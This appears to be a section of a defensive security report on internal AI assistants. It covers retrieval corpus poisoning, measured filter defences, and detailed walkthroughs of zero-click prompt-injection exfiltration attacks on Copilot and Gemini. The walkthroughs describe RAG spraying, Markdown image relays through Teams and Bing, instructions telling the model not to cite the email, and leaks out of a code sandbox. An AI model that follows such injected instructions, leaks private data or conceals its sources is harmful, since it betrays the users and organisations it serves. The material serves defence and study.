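### How closely do the experiments resemble a company's assistant?

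Most of the laboratory tests used short factual questions with one correct answer, such as who wrote a particular piece of music. This makes success easy to count, but employees also ask for summaries, comparisons and advice. A planted text may change one sentence in such an answer without controlling its conclusion. Some researchers have tried to measure broader effects. Xu and colleagues describe Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that shifts a system's stance on a topic without the attacker needing to know the exact questions. But they found that 14 of 15 studies devoted to evaluation relied mainly on fixed questions or cases.

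More elaborate systems reduced the success of PoisonedRAG but did not stop it. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which trains the model to assess the retrieved text and its own answer, and CRAG, which uses a separate model to grade the retrieved chunks. The simple version of the attack succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions with Self-RAG and 74% to 78% with CRAG. Its success rate was lowest, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering. An agent writes its own search queries, which may not match the question in the planted text.

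These experiments also searched by vectors alone, while Mu and colleagues report that hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, has become the mainstream approach. Keyword matching probably would not stop PoisonedRAG, because a planted text that repeats the question contains all its keywords. The repetition should also help the text rank highly if the system uses a reranker.

Hybrid search should protect better against the black-hole attack. A common way to merge the vector and keyword result lists gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points for every list it appears in. A planted chunk that ranks first by vector but matches no keywords gets 1/61, or 0.016. A genuine chunk that ranks fifteenth by vector and first by keyword gets 1/75 + 1/61, or 0.030, and places higher in the merged list. A reranker without keyword search is weaker protection because it can rank only the chunks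 it receives. Li and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time with the largest number of reranked candidates they tested.

Using public corpora could bias the results in either direction. A model has often learned the answer to a Wikipedia question in training, so a false document may be less likely to change its answer. It has not learned an insurer's internal rules, so a false guideline might be more effective. But a company may have the same rule in a manual, a training course and dozens of emails, and the planted text would then compete with more passages that state the rule correctly.

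The models in these tests are also old or small. Newer models have long since succeeded PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and ToxicRAG's largest target had 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found that newer models often accept fabricated evidence too, but the researchers placed that evidence directly in the prompt, so they tested only the generation condition.

Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. With a single planted text, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 83% of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but 22% to 46% in tests by Lu and colleagues, who used the same three question sets with different models, embeddings and corpora. An attacker's chance of success against a particular company could lie well outside both ranges.

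There are few publicly confirmed cases of corpus poisoning inside companies, but this is weak evidence that it rarely happens. A planted guideline looks much like an outdated one, so an employee who finds the error will probably correct the file without asking who wrote it or why. A company that discovers a deliberate attack by one of its own staff also has little reason to announce it.

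## How can planted documents be kept out, resisted and traced?

A company can act against a planted document before indexing it, when the search returns it, when the model reads it, and after it has misled someone. Defence research has paid least attention to the corpus itself. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 begin by planting content, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies deal mainly with protecting or repairing the corpus. Two of those four cover proving a document's origin, and two trace wrong answers back to stored passages. The advice below on admitting documents and restoring a corpus is therefore based mostly on engineering judgement about how the attacks work. The figures for filters and answering methods come from experiments.

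### Controls on what enters the corpus

A company can divide its corpus into collections with different rules. At the insurer, they might look like this:

| Collection | Who can add documents | Check before indexing | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative: claims guidelines, staff rules | Named owners | A second person approves each version | What the rules are |
| Working: team folders, wiki pages | Employees | Automatic scans | Background, with the author's name shown |
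| External: tickets, mail, supplier files, synced websites | Outsiders | Quarantine until the scans finish | What that customer, supplier or site said |

Under these rules, the assistant can use a customer's ticket to help the officer with claim 4471, but not to decide what the policy covers. External text enters the authoritative collection only if an owner approves it.

The approval has to apply to an exact version, as it does with a signed system prompt. Otherwise an employee could get a harmless guideline approved and then change one line. Approval takes reviewers' time, so it suits a few hundred guidelines better than thousands of tickets. A reviewer may still miss a plausible false sentence.

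The connector should record each document's source system, author's account, time and version, and the ingestion software should copy this record onto every chunk of the document. The record must not rely on the document's own text, because an attacker can write "issued by the legal department" in a file. Even a reliable record proves only who supplied a document, so the contents may still be false.

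A scanner can find hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the image with character recognition, and comparing the result with the text that the ingestion software extracted. White letters on a white page appear only in the extracted text. This comparison would not catch Eve's false sales report, because all its sentences were visible.

Adding genuine documents also helps. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote extra texts that each began with a target question and stated the correct answer. On Natural Questions, five such texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and 30 cut it to 3%. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% with five texts and to 20% with 30.

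An insurer could similarly write several approved question-and-answer entries for each of its most important rules. These entries protect only the questions the insurer anticipates, and someone has to update all of a rule's entries when it changes.

### Filters on what the search returns

The search can favour trusted sources by multiplying each chunk's similarity score by a weight for its source. In the earlier example, the planted chunk D scored 0.96, ahead of the genuine chunks A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. If guidelines have a weight of 1 and tickets 0.7, D, which came from a ticket, falls to 0.67. That puts it second, so a search for two chunks still returns it. A ticket weight of 0.6 lowers D to 0.58, below B, and keeps it out of the results, but also makes useful tickets harder to find.

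Xu and colleagues list one such method, RA-RAG. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) added source trust to their own filter, but in their data a document's source always revealed whether it was planted. Their results therefore don't show how well trust weights would work against an employee using an ordinary account.

Kumar and Sahaym also compared ten filters on the same retrieved passages. In one test they used PoisonedRAG's original texts for Natural Questions, then deleted the copy of the target question from each and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the planted texts, but most filters caught fewer of them:

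| Filter | What it looks for | Planted passages missed, before and after the deletion | Genuine passages removed, before and after | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Wording that a language model finds unlikely | 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGuard | Uneven wording and unusual similarity to the question | 19%, 76% | 6.5%, 6.1% | 0.5 seconds |
| DRS | Abnormal vectors | 85%, 93% | 15%, 16% | Under 0.001 seconds |
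| Duplicate removal | Copies and near-copies | 68%, 99% | 0.5%, 0.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 4.5%, 17% | 2.5%, 12% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 0%, 7% | 15%, 15% | 0.13 seconds |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | Passages that contradict the others | 94%, 87% | 46%, 39% | 7.3 seconds |

The times are for an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The test used only 40 questions and a corpus of 24,295 documents. In a corpus of millions, the search would probably return fewer of the shortened texts.

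RAGuard's result shows that a filter's measured performance can depend heavily on a quirk of the test. Of 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least eight used planted texts containing the target question, and 12 did not report how many genuine passages the deployed filter removed. A high detection rate on texts that contain the question may not carry over to a false guideline written by an employee.

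More fundamentally, duplicate removal cannot catch a document planted only once, and a single document was often enough in the ToxicRAG tests by Lu and colleagues. It could also discard the repeated genuine entries that made the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark less effective, so the company should exempt its approved entries.

Filters that look for abnormal vectors are suited to attacks that insert vectors directly, because an ordinary false document gets an ordinary vector. Li and colleagues found that detection worked against some routes for their own black-hole attack but failed against others. They also tried to stop centrally placed vectors from matching so many questions, but this either greatly reduced retrieval accuracy or gave little protection.

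Some detectors check the similarity scores of the retrieved passages for unusual patterns, such as a large gap. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set two of these detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. A lone planted passage probably stands out because it scores far above the genuine ones, whereas five can fill all the places in the results with similarly high scores.

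Attackers can also adapt to a filter by trial and error. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter against a simulated attacker who could learn whether a document had passed and reword it, with up to 500 attempts per document. About 98% of the resulting documents got through. An employee could try something similar by planting a document, asking the assistant questions and checking whether it uses the document.

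### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits the influence of planted passages without having to identify them. It has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not those drawn from other passages.

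Suppose the search returns ten passages about burst geysers, two of them planted. For each passage, the model answers "covered", "not covered" or "I don't know", and both planted passages produce "not covered":

| Answers from the eight genuine passages | Final vote, "covered" to "not covered" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 covered, 1 not covered, 1 don't know | 6 to 3 | "Covered" wins, whatever the planted passages contain |
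| 4 covered, 2 not covered, 2 don't know | 4 to 4 | A tie, so there is no guarantee |
| 1 covered, 7 don't know | 1 to 2 | The false answer wins |

The majority is certain to hold if

a − b > m

where a is the number of genuine passages supporting the leading answer, b is the number supporting the runner-up, and m is the number of planted passages. In the first row, 6 − 1 is 5, which is more than 2. In the second, 4 − 2 is exactly 2, which is not enough. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, because each planted passage still has only one vote. But it protects the answer that most genuine passages support, even if those passages are out of date.

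The situation in the third row is common. Zhang and colleagues found that most searches on the original Natural Questions corpus returned only one text with the correct answer. The approved question-and-answer entries would also help here by giving the correct answer more votes.

Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "covered" and "the policy pays for this", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. In the main tests, a keyword had to appear in three answers or in a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", whichever number was smaller. With ten such answers, the threshold is two, so two planted passages that agree can get a false keyword through.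 A higher threshold would block that keyword but also discard more genuine ones.

When one of ten passages was planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. When five were planted, they could not guarantee any correct answers. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual.

### Comparing RobustRAG and TrustRAG

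TrustRAG first clusters the retrieved passages and removes those that are suspiciously similar in meaning and wording, as PoisonedRAG's five texts are. The model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflicts.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. These are some of their results on Natural Questions:

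| Defence | False answers under PoisonedRAG | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | False answers under CorruptRAG | Refusals caused by a planted instruction | Correct answers when the search returned nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust | 57% | 39% | 62% | 7% | 98% |
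| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 53% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 1% | 82% |

In the last column, the attack failed because the search never returned the planted texts, so the results indicate how each defence affects ordinary answers. RobustRAG lost 15 percentage points and TrustRAG lost 17. The true loss may be smaller, because the researchers chose questions the undefended system normally answered. Nearly all of RobustRAG's loss came from answering "I don't know", which is less harmful than a wrong answer about a claim.

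TrustRAG's low rates of false answers may not hold against an attacker who plants only one text per question, which is all CorruptRAG needs. Planted texts filled nearly all five places in the search results under both PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, so the benchmark must have planted about five per question. TrustRAG's clustering is designed to detect groups of similar texts like these.

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of both defences with a single planted passage. A second model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. TrustRAG cut the share that did from 35% to 11% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 7% on Natural Questions. RobustRAG's keyword version cut it to 20% on Natural Questions but did not clearly help on HotpotQA, perhaps because those questions require facts from more than one passage. TrustRAG seems to help against single planted documents as well, but it can also cause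 errors. Dahal and Xiong read 40 HotpotQA answers that had changed and found that TrustRAG had prevented 16 false answers and introduced six.

One test of TrustRAG did not show how it affected ordinary accuracy, because the judging model gave no clear verdict on 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers and 139 of 200 Natural Questions answers.

The other qualification, which matters more for an internal assistant, is that TrustRAG's filter can leave the model with no passages to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released filter on the top five passages for each of 100 questions. It removed all five for 84 questions, usually because all five were planted. The model then has to answer from its training, which does not cover the insurer's internal rules. TrustRAG's 68% accuracy under attack is therefore a poor guide to how well it would answer questions about company documents.

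An attacker who knows about TrustRAG can also make the planted texts less alike. In tests on medical questions, Kumar and Sahaym did this by adding ordinary sentences with their words shuffled. The share of planted texts that TrustRAG's first stage missed rose from 0% to 83%, and the search still returned 96% of the planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether the second stage would have prevented the false answers. The second stage also requires extra model computation, which the 0.13 seconds in the filter table does not include.

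Xu and colleagues also list AV Filter, which looks for suspicious passages using the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word). If four passages each receive 10% of the attention and a fifth receives 60%, the variance is high and the fifth looks suspicious. But a genuine passage may also attract most of the attention if it is the only one that answers the question. According to Kumar and Sahaym, AV Filter wrongly removed between 5% and 45% of genuine passages in its published tests. Several planted passages could also share the attention evenly, which should make them harder to detect. To use AV Filter, the company needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial services usually don't provide.

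Telling the model to be careful can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsement of the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A company should test such a warning before relying on it.

Combining defences seems more promising than perfecting one. In tests in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), lightweight filters alone were not enough, and combining defences at retrieval and generation worked best.

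### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose an officer reports that the assistant wrongly rejected a geyser claim. If the security log lists the chunks retrieved for that answer, investigators can rerun the model with the same question and chunks to see whether the error recurs. They then need to find out which chunks caused it.

Removing one chunk at a time may not reveal this, because if five planted chunks make the same false statement, the answer will probably stay wrong whichever one investigators remove. They should also give the model each chunk alone. Dahal and Xiong found that a single planted passage was enough to reproduce the false answer in 91 of 92 successful attacks on Natural Questions. When they removed all the planted passages, 87 of 90 newly induced false answers disappeared.

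Testing chunks one at a time can miss an attack that relies on a genuine document. Dahal and Xiong also wrote passages designed to mislead only in combination with genuine evidence. In their main test, 27 of 311 attempts succeeded, and seven of those worked only when the model saw both the passage and the genuine evidence. If investigators find nothing by testing single chunks, they should test pairs.

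RAGForensics automates the search by asking a language model which retrieved texts led to a reported wrong answer. A related method, *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each text's responsibility using signals from retrieval and the answer. Kumar and Sahaym's review indicates that both evaluations used planted texts containing the target question. The evaluations may therefore overstate how well the methods would find planted texts that read more naturally. Neither method can distinguish a planted guideline from a legitimate but outdated one.

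### Removing the document and its effects

After saving a copy as evidence, the company should clean up in an order that prevents the document from returning:

1. Remove or block the document in the source system. Otherwise the connector may import it again.
2. Delete its chunks and vectors from every index, including older versions.
3. Delete cached answers and saved memories that drew on it. This requires the assistant to have stored the source of each one.
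4. Look for new documents that repeat the false claim, such as the plan that Bob wrote from Eve's sales figures.

If investigators cannot tell how many documents the attacker planted, the company can restore a snapshot of the corpus from before the attacker's first known change, then check later documents before adding them back. The snapshot will also contain old access lists and files that people have since deleted. The company must apply the current permissions and deletions before reopening the assistant, or it could expose restricted documents. If the attacker could write to the vector store, the company should also recompute the vectors from the checked text.

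Investigators can also use the log to find whose answers may have been affected. Suppose 60 officers made 400 requests that retrieved the false guideline. Some of the answers may have been correct, so investigators can rerun each request with and without the guideline and start with the requests whose answers change. They need to run each version several times because a model's answers vary. If the company has already deleted the conversations, it cannot rerun the requests and should contact all 60 officers. It also has to reopen the claims they rejected, because correcting the corpus does not change decisions already made.

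## How can an outsider's email or web page make the assistant leak internal data?

A planted document usually harms a company by misleading its staff, but hidden instructions in an email can also make the assistant send company data to the person who wrote them. This requires the assistant to read an outsider's text, have access to private data, and have some way to send data out.

Suppose a claimant sends the insurance officer an email about claim 4471 containing an instruction to add the insurer's internal notes on the claim to the web address of a picture. The officer never opens the email, but when she asks the assistant for a summary of the claim, the search returns both the email and the notes. The model follows the instruction and writes an answer that embeds a picture from the claimant's web server, with the notes copied into the picture's address. To load the picture, the officer's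 browser sends the whole address to the server, which logs it. The claimant can then read the notes in the log, even if the picture never existed.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant normally. Removing any one of the three ingredients would stop it, but companies want all three because an assistant is more useful if it can read customers' emails, search internal files, and produce links, images and documents.

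### Why permission checks do not stop it

Permission-aware retrieval correctly lets both texts through, because the email is in the officer's mailbox and the claim is in her queue. The leak happens afterwards, when the model treats the email as an instruction about the claim.

These attacks rely on the application having the same access permissions as the user (Microsoft, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem.

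Permissions limit the loss, since the attacker can get only what that employee can read. Overshared folders increase how much that is. Companies can also exclude labelled files from Microsoft 365 Copilot, although the fault with confidential emails in January 2026 showed that the exclusion can fail.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who has no Copilot login or other inside access and can only email an employee who sometimes uses Copilot. The attack had to get past several controls in turn.

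For the attack to work, Copilot had to retrieve the email as context for an employee's question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding, human resources questions and leave. After software split the email into chunks, each chunk resembled a different kind of question. Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying".

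An attacker's email is more likely to be retrieved if it covers many subjects. Suppose an employee's questions are spread evenly over 20 subjects, and each chunk of an email is relevant to only one. An email on one subject then has a 5% chance of matching each question and a 40% chance of matching at least one of ten (1 − 0.95^10). An email on ten subjects has a 50% chance per question and a 99.9% chance over ten questions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in its demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

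Microsoft screened incoming text with an injection classifier, a program trained to recognise hidden instructions before they reach the model. The email never mentioned AI or Copilot, and its instructions read like requests to the recipient, so the classifier missed them.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. Its link filter removed outside links written in the most common Markdown style, which puts the web address right after the link's text. The filter did not cover Markdown's reference style, which puts a label in the sentence and the address on a separate line. An attacker could therefore use a reference-style link to steal data, but only if the employee clicked it.

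Markdown images can use the same reference style as the link, and browsers load images automatically, so replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click.

Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include Microsoft Teams, which had a preview service that would fetch any web address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but that one required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

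The email also included a request that the reader not refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it. Eve used a similar trick in the false sales report.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as making Copilot access internal files. In the chain that Ravia published, the attacker instructed the model to take the most sensitive item already in its context. The context could include the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved to answer the employee's question, but the attacker did not choose what Copilot searched for.

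Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything and, according to Ravia, could not have prevented the attack through their settings.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The next two attacks began with a link instead of an email. Varonis, a data security company, found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot and published it in June 2026.

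In SearchLeak, the attacker's link opened Copilot's search page with instructions already filled in as the question. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that when the victim clicked, Copilot could follow these instructions, search for data the victim was allowed to see, and embed it in outgoing requests. The Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Varonis's account, lists emails, calendars, files and security codes among the data at risk. A stolen security code could help an attacker log in to another service if used before it expired.

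The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out. The data left through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which relayed it much as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia published in 2025.

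Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and rated it critical, but gave it 6.5 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for Copilot search links containing unusual text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-24301, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that enterprise customers were unaffected, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026). The flaw can still matter to an employer whose staff connect work accounts to a personal assistant.

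CoSnitch also used a link with a question filled in, but an undocumented setting in the address made Copilot submit the question as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why automatic submission would not work. The submitted text was an instruction to search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and put the results in a web address. Copilot then fetched that address using its feature for summarising web pages. In one test, the researchers used Copilot to retrieve an email containing a password.

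Copilot's own page-fetching service sent the outgoing request, so a list of permitted image domains in the browser could not have blocked it. Encoding the data also helped it get past filters that look for passwords or API keys in outgoing traffic. The assumption that a person had chosen to submit the question was the first safeguard to fail.

Varonis also found that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory if the user asked Copilot to summarize the page. These instructions survived a password change and stayed active until the user deleted them, though the data theft did not depend on them. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026.

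Microsoft 365 Copilot also has a long-term memory (Microsoft, 2026). Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on it, CVE-2026-24299, that combined planted memories with data theft. According to daily.dev's summary, the data left when Copilot's preview of a web document requested a font. A filter that checks only links and images would miss that request. Microsoft patched these flaws in early 2026.

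### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later. The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025.

Each attack starts with an email that Copilot later retrieves for an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed in all three, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The data left in three different ways:

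| Flaw | How the data left | What failed after the injection | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server | The network isolation around the code | 17 September |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data in a link, and Microsoft's servers later requested the link | Control over links in generated files and over the servers that process them | 11 November |
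| CVE-2026-124115 | The browser loaded an image through Bing, which passed the request on | The restriction on where images may come from | 15 November |

The attack through generated files is the hardest for an employee to notice. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests the data leaked one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Monitoring of the chat alone would have missed the leak.

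The code attack broke Microsoft's documented guarantee that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs Python. Microsoft raised the flaw's severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the fix for the code sandbox took 28 to 50 days and the fix for the Bing relay took 87 to 109. Microsoft made all the changes on its servers, so customers had nothing to install.

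### Did anyone use these attacks?

Cato knows of no customers harmed by ReLeak, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. ThaiCERT said there were no reports of active attacks using SearchLeak. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

The researchers' statements are weaker evidence than Microsoft's because outside companies cannot search Microsoft's server logs. A victim would also have had trouble noticing the attack. In EchoLeak, the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image, and the browser contacted only a Microsoft domain. Varonis says CoSnitch's outgoing request looked like any other page request from Copilot.

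The researchers who found these flaws have a commercial interest. Cato sells AI security products, Varonis sells data security, and Ravia's article promotes his team's protective software. But Microsoft assigned or acknowledged vulnerability numbers and changed its service, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real. It is less clear how reliably an attacker could have used them. Neither Ravia nor Varonis gives a success rate, and a demonstration that works on the researchers' own accounts may fail in a mailbox full of other messages.

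### The same pattern at Google

Noma Security, which also sells AI security, found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes how the attack, GeminiJack, could begin with a shared document about budgets. When an employee later asked Gemini for the company's budgets, it would retrieve the document and follow the instructions hidden in it.

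Those instructions could start a new search for whatever the attacker chose, such as emails from the sales department or every document containing the word "salary". Gemini then put the results at the end of an image address on the attacker's domain, according to SC Media. The employee still received the budget information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the attack required no click and triggered no security controls. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw.

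A later attack on Gemini leaked data through calendar events instead of a web address. Dataconomy (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation and created a new event with private calendar data in its description, where the attacker could read it. Link filters and image restrictions don't apply to this attack because the data stays inside the calendar service.

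### How well do the defences work?

Microsoft's 2025 post divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Classifiers and markings on untrusted text are probabilistic. A rule that blocks all outside images is deterministic if it covers every way of loading them.

Injection classifiers can stop crude attacks, such as an email that tells Copilot to ignore its instructions. They struggle with emails like EchoLeak's because business mail is full of genuine instructions, such as a manager's "Please collect the files on claim 4471." A classifier strict enough to block such requests would also block much of the mail that employees want summarised. Ravia adds that classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are scarce.

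Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. An attacker could do the same with their own Copilot subscription before sending anything, so the target company would see only the finished email.

Microsoft's Spotlighting method changes how untrusted outside text appears in the prompt and tells the model not to obey text in that form. The simplest of its three versions puts a random marker before and after the text. Another inserts a symbol between all the words. The third encodes the text, for example with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cover" becomes "pbire".

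Encoding separates outside text from the user's words most clearly, but the model has to decode the text before summarising it and may make mistakes. In every version, the model still processes the hostile instruction, so the defence depends on the model not following it. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker partly by how a text sounds, so marking the text can only reduce the chance that the model follows the instruction. Microsoft's post gives no figures for how much Spotlighting or the company's classifier, Prompt Shields, reduces that chance.

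EchoLeak got past the link and image filters because they checked only for particular ways of writing a link. Adding the reference style to the filters fixes that case, but the next attacker can look for another style that the browser accepts and the filters miss. It would be safer for the application to parse the answer once, build the displayed page from a short list of permitted elements, and discard everything else.

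The filter also has to cover everything the assistant produces, not just chat answers, because saved Word files, web previews and calendar events can carry data out too.

The domain allow-list that Ravia printed had 29 entries. Some covered whole families of addresses, including every SharePoint site, and anyone with a Microsoft subscription can create a SharePoint site. If any permitted service will fetch an address supplied by a stranger, the browser can reach the whole internet through that service. Teams and Bing both fetched such addresses.

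A company that runs its own assistant can keep the list much shorter, because it does not have to support all of Microsoft's products. It could serve every image from one server that holds only approved files and never fetches anything from elsewhere.

**Sandboxed code.** A sandbox with no network connection should prevent code from sending data directly, whether or not the model recognises an attack. The ReLeak attacks showed that this isolation can fail, so a company should test it by trying to connect out from inside the sandbox, and test again after updates. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports that the documented block on outgoing traffic did not hold. Even perfect isolation would leave one gap, because code inside the sandbox can produce a file that another service opens later.

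**User consent.** Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This approval step works if the user sees what will be sent and to whom, but not if the application treats a click on a link as consent to everything the link contains, as happened with CoSnitch.

### Why closing one outlet left others open

Microsoft says in its 2025 post that when researchers report a way of stealing data, it also looks for variants. But SearchLeak and then ReLeak used Bing as a relay after Microsoft had closed the similar route through Teams. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made".

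One reason is that different software sends the data in each case:

| Outlet | What makes the outgoing request | Would the browser's image allow-list apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Image through Teams or Bing | The browser, then a Microsoft server | Yes, but it permits the relay |
| Page summary in CoSnitch | Copilot's page-fetching service | No |
| Link in a generated file | Microsoft's document-processing servers | No |
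| Python code | The sandbox | No |
| Calendar event | The calendar service, when it shares the event | No |

Different teams probably maintain these components, and each request looks normal for the component that makes it. A document service, for instance, may look up links in files for legitimate reasons. It cannot detect that the model copied part of a link from a confidential email unless the file carries some record of where the data came from. New features add more ways for data to leave the company, and a company may not recognize this when it turns one on.

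Several controls in a row also give less protection than they seem to, because they do not fail at random. If they did, four controls that each stopped 90% of attacks would let only one attack in 10,000 through. Once an attacker finds a link style that the filter misses, however, that style works every time until somebody fixes the filter. The attacker can find a way past each of the four controls separately and then combine the methods, as Aim Labs did. The controls still make the first attack harder, and fixing any one of the four would have stopped that particular attack.

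Closing every outlet completely is harder still. Microsoft's post mentions covert channels, in which an attacker learns something by observing whether the assistant used a tool. Each observation can reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty bits are enough to identify a six-digit security code, since 2^20 is slightly more than the million possible codes. A 3,000-character claims note, stored at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 bits. Blocking the outlets that can carry a lot of data therefore protects documents well, even if a short secret can still leak through a covert channel.

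Microsoft advises developers to expect that some injections will succeed and to combine several kinds of defence. One defence it recommends is information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what that data can influence.

A company can also remove an ingredient of the attack instead of blocking outlets. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak reportedly included options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. If the model never receives an outsider's email together with internal files, that email cannot make it leak them, whichever outlets are open. This would be inconvenient for the insurer, whose officers spend much of their day comparing customers' emails with internal claims notes.

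## Which design limits the damage when one layer fails?

The insurer's officers have to compare customers' emails with internal notes, so the insurer can't protect itself just by keeping the two apart. Its login checks, permission filters or link filters may also fail, as they have in real products. A sound design therefore limits what an attacker gains when one of them fails.

### Separate stores and narrow accounts

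An intruder who injects SQL acts with the permissions of the database account behind the vulnerable endpoint. By CodeWall's account, one faulty endpoint at McKinsey opened the whole database behind Lilli. A company can contain such a flaw by keeping prompts, chunks, conversations and access lists in separate stores, and by giving each service its own account with only the permissions it needs. At the insurer, the accounts might look like this:

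| Service | Search records | Conversations | System prompts | Chunks | Access lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search recorder | Insert | None | None | None | None |
| Chat service | None | Read, insert | Read | None | None |
| Retrieval service | None | None | None | Read | Read |
| Ingestion software | None | None | None | Insert, update, delete | Insert, update, delete |
| Prompt release system | None | None | Insert new versions | None | None |

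An administrator gives the search recorder its only permission with one command:

`GRANT INSERT ON searches TO search_recorder`

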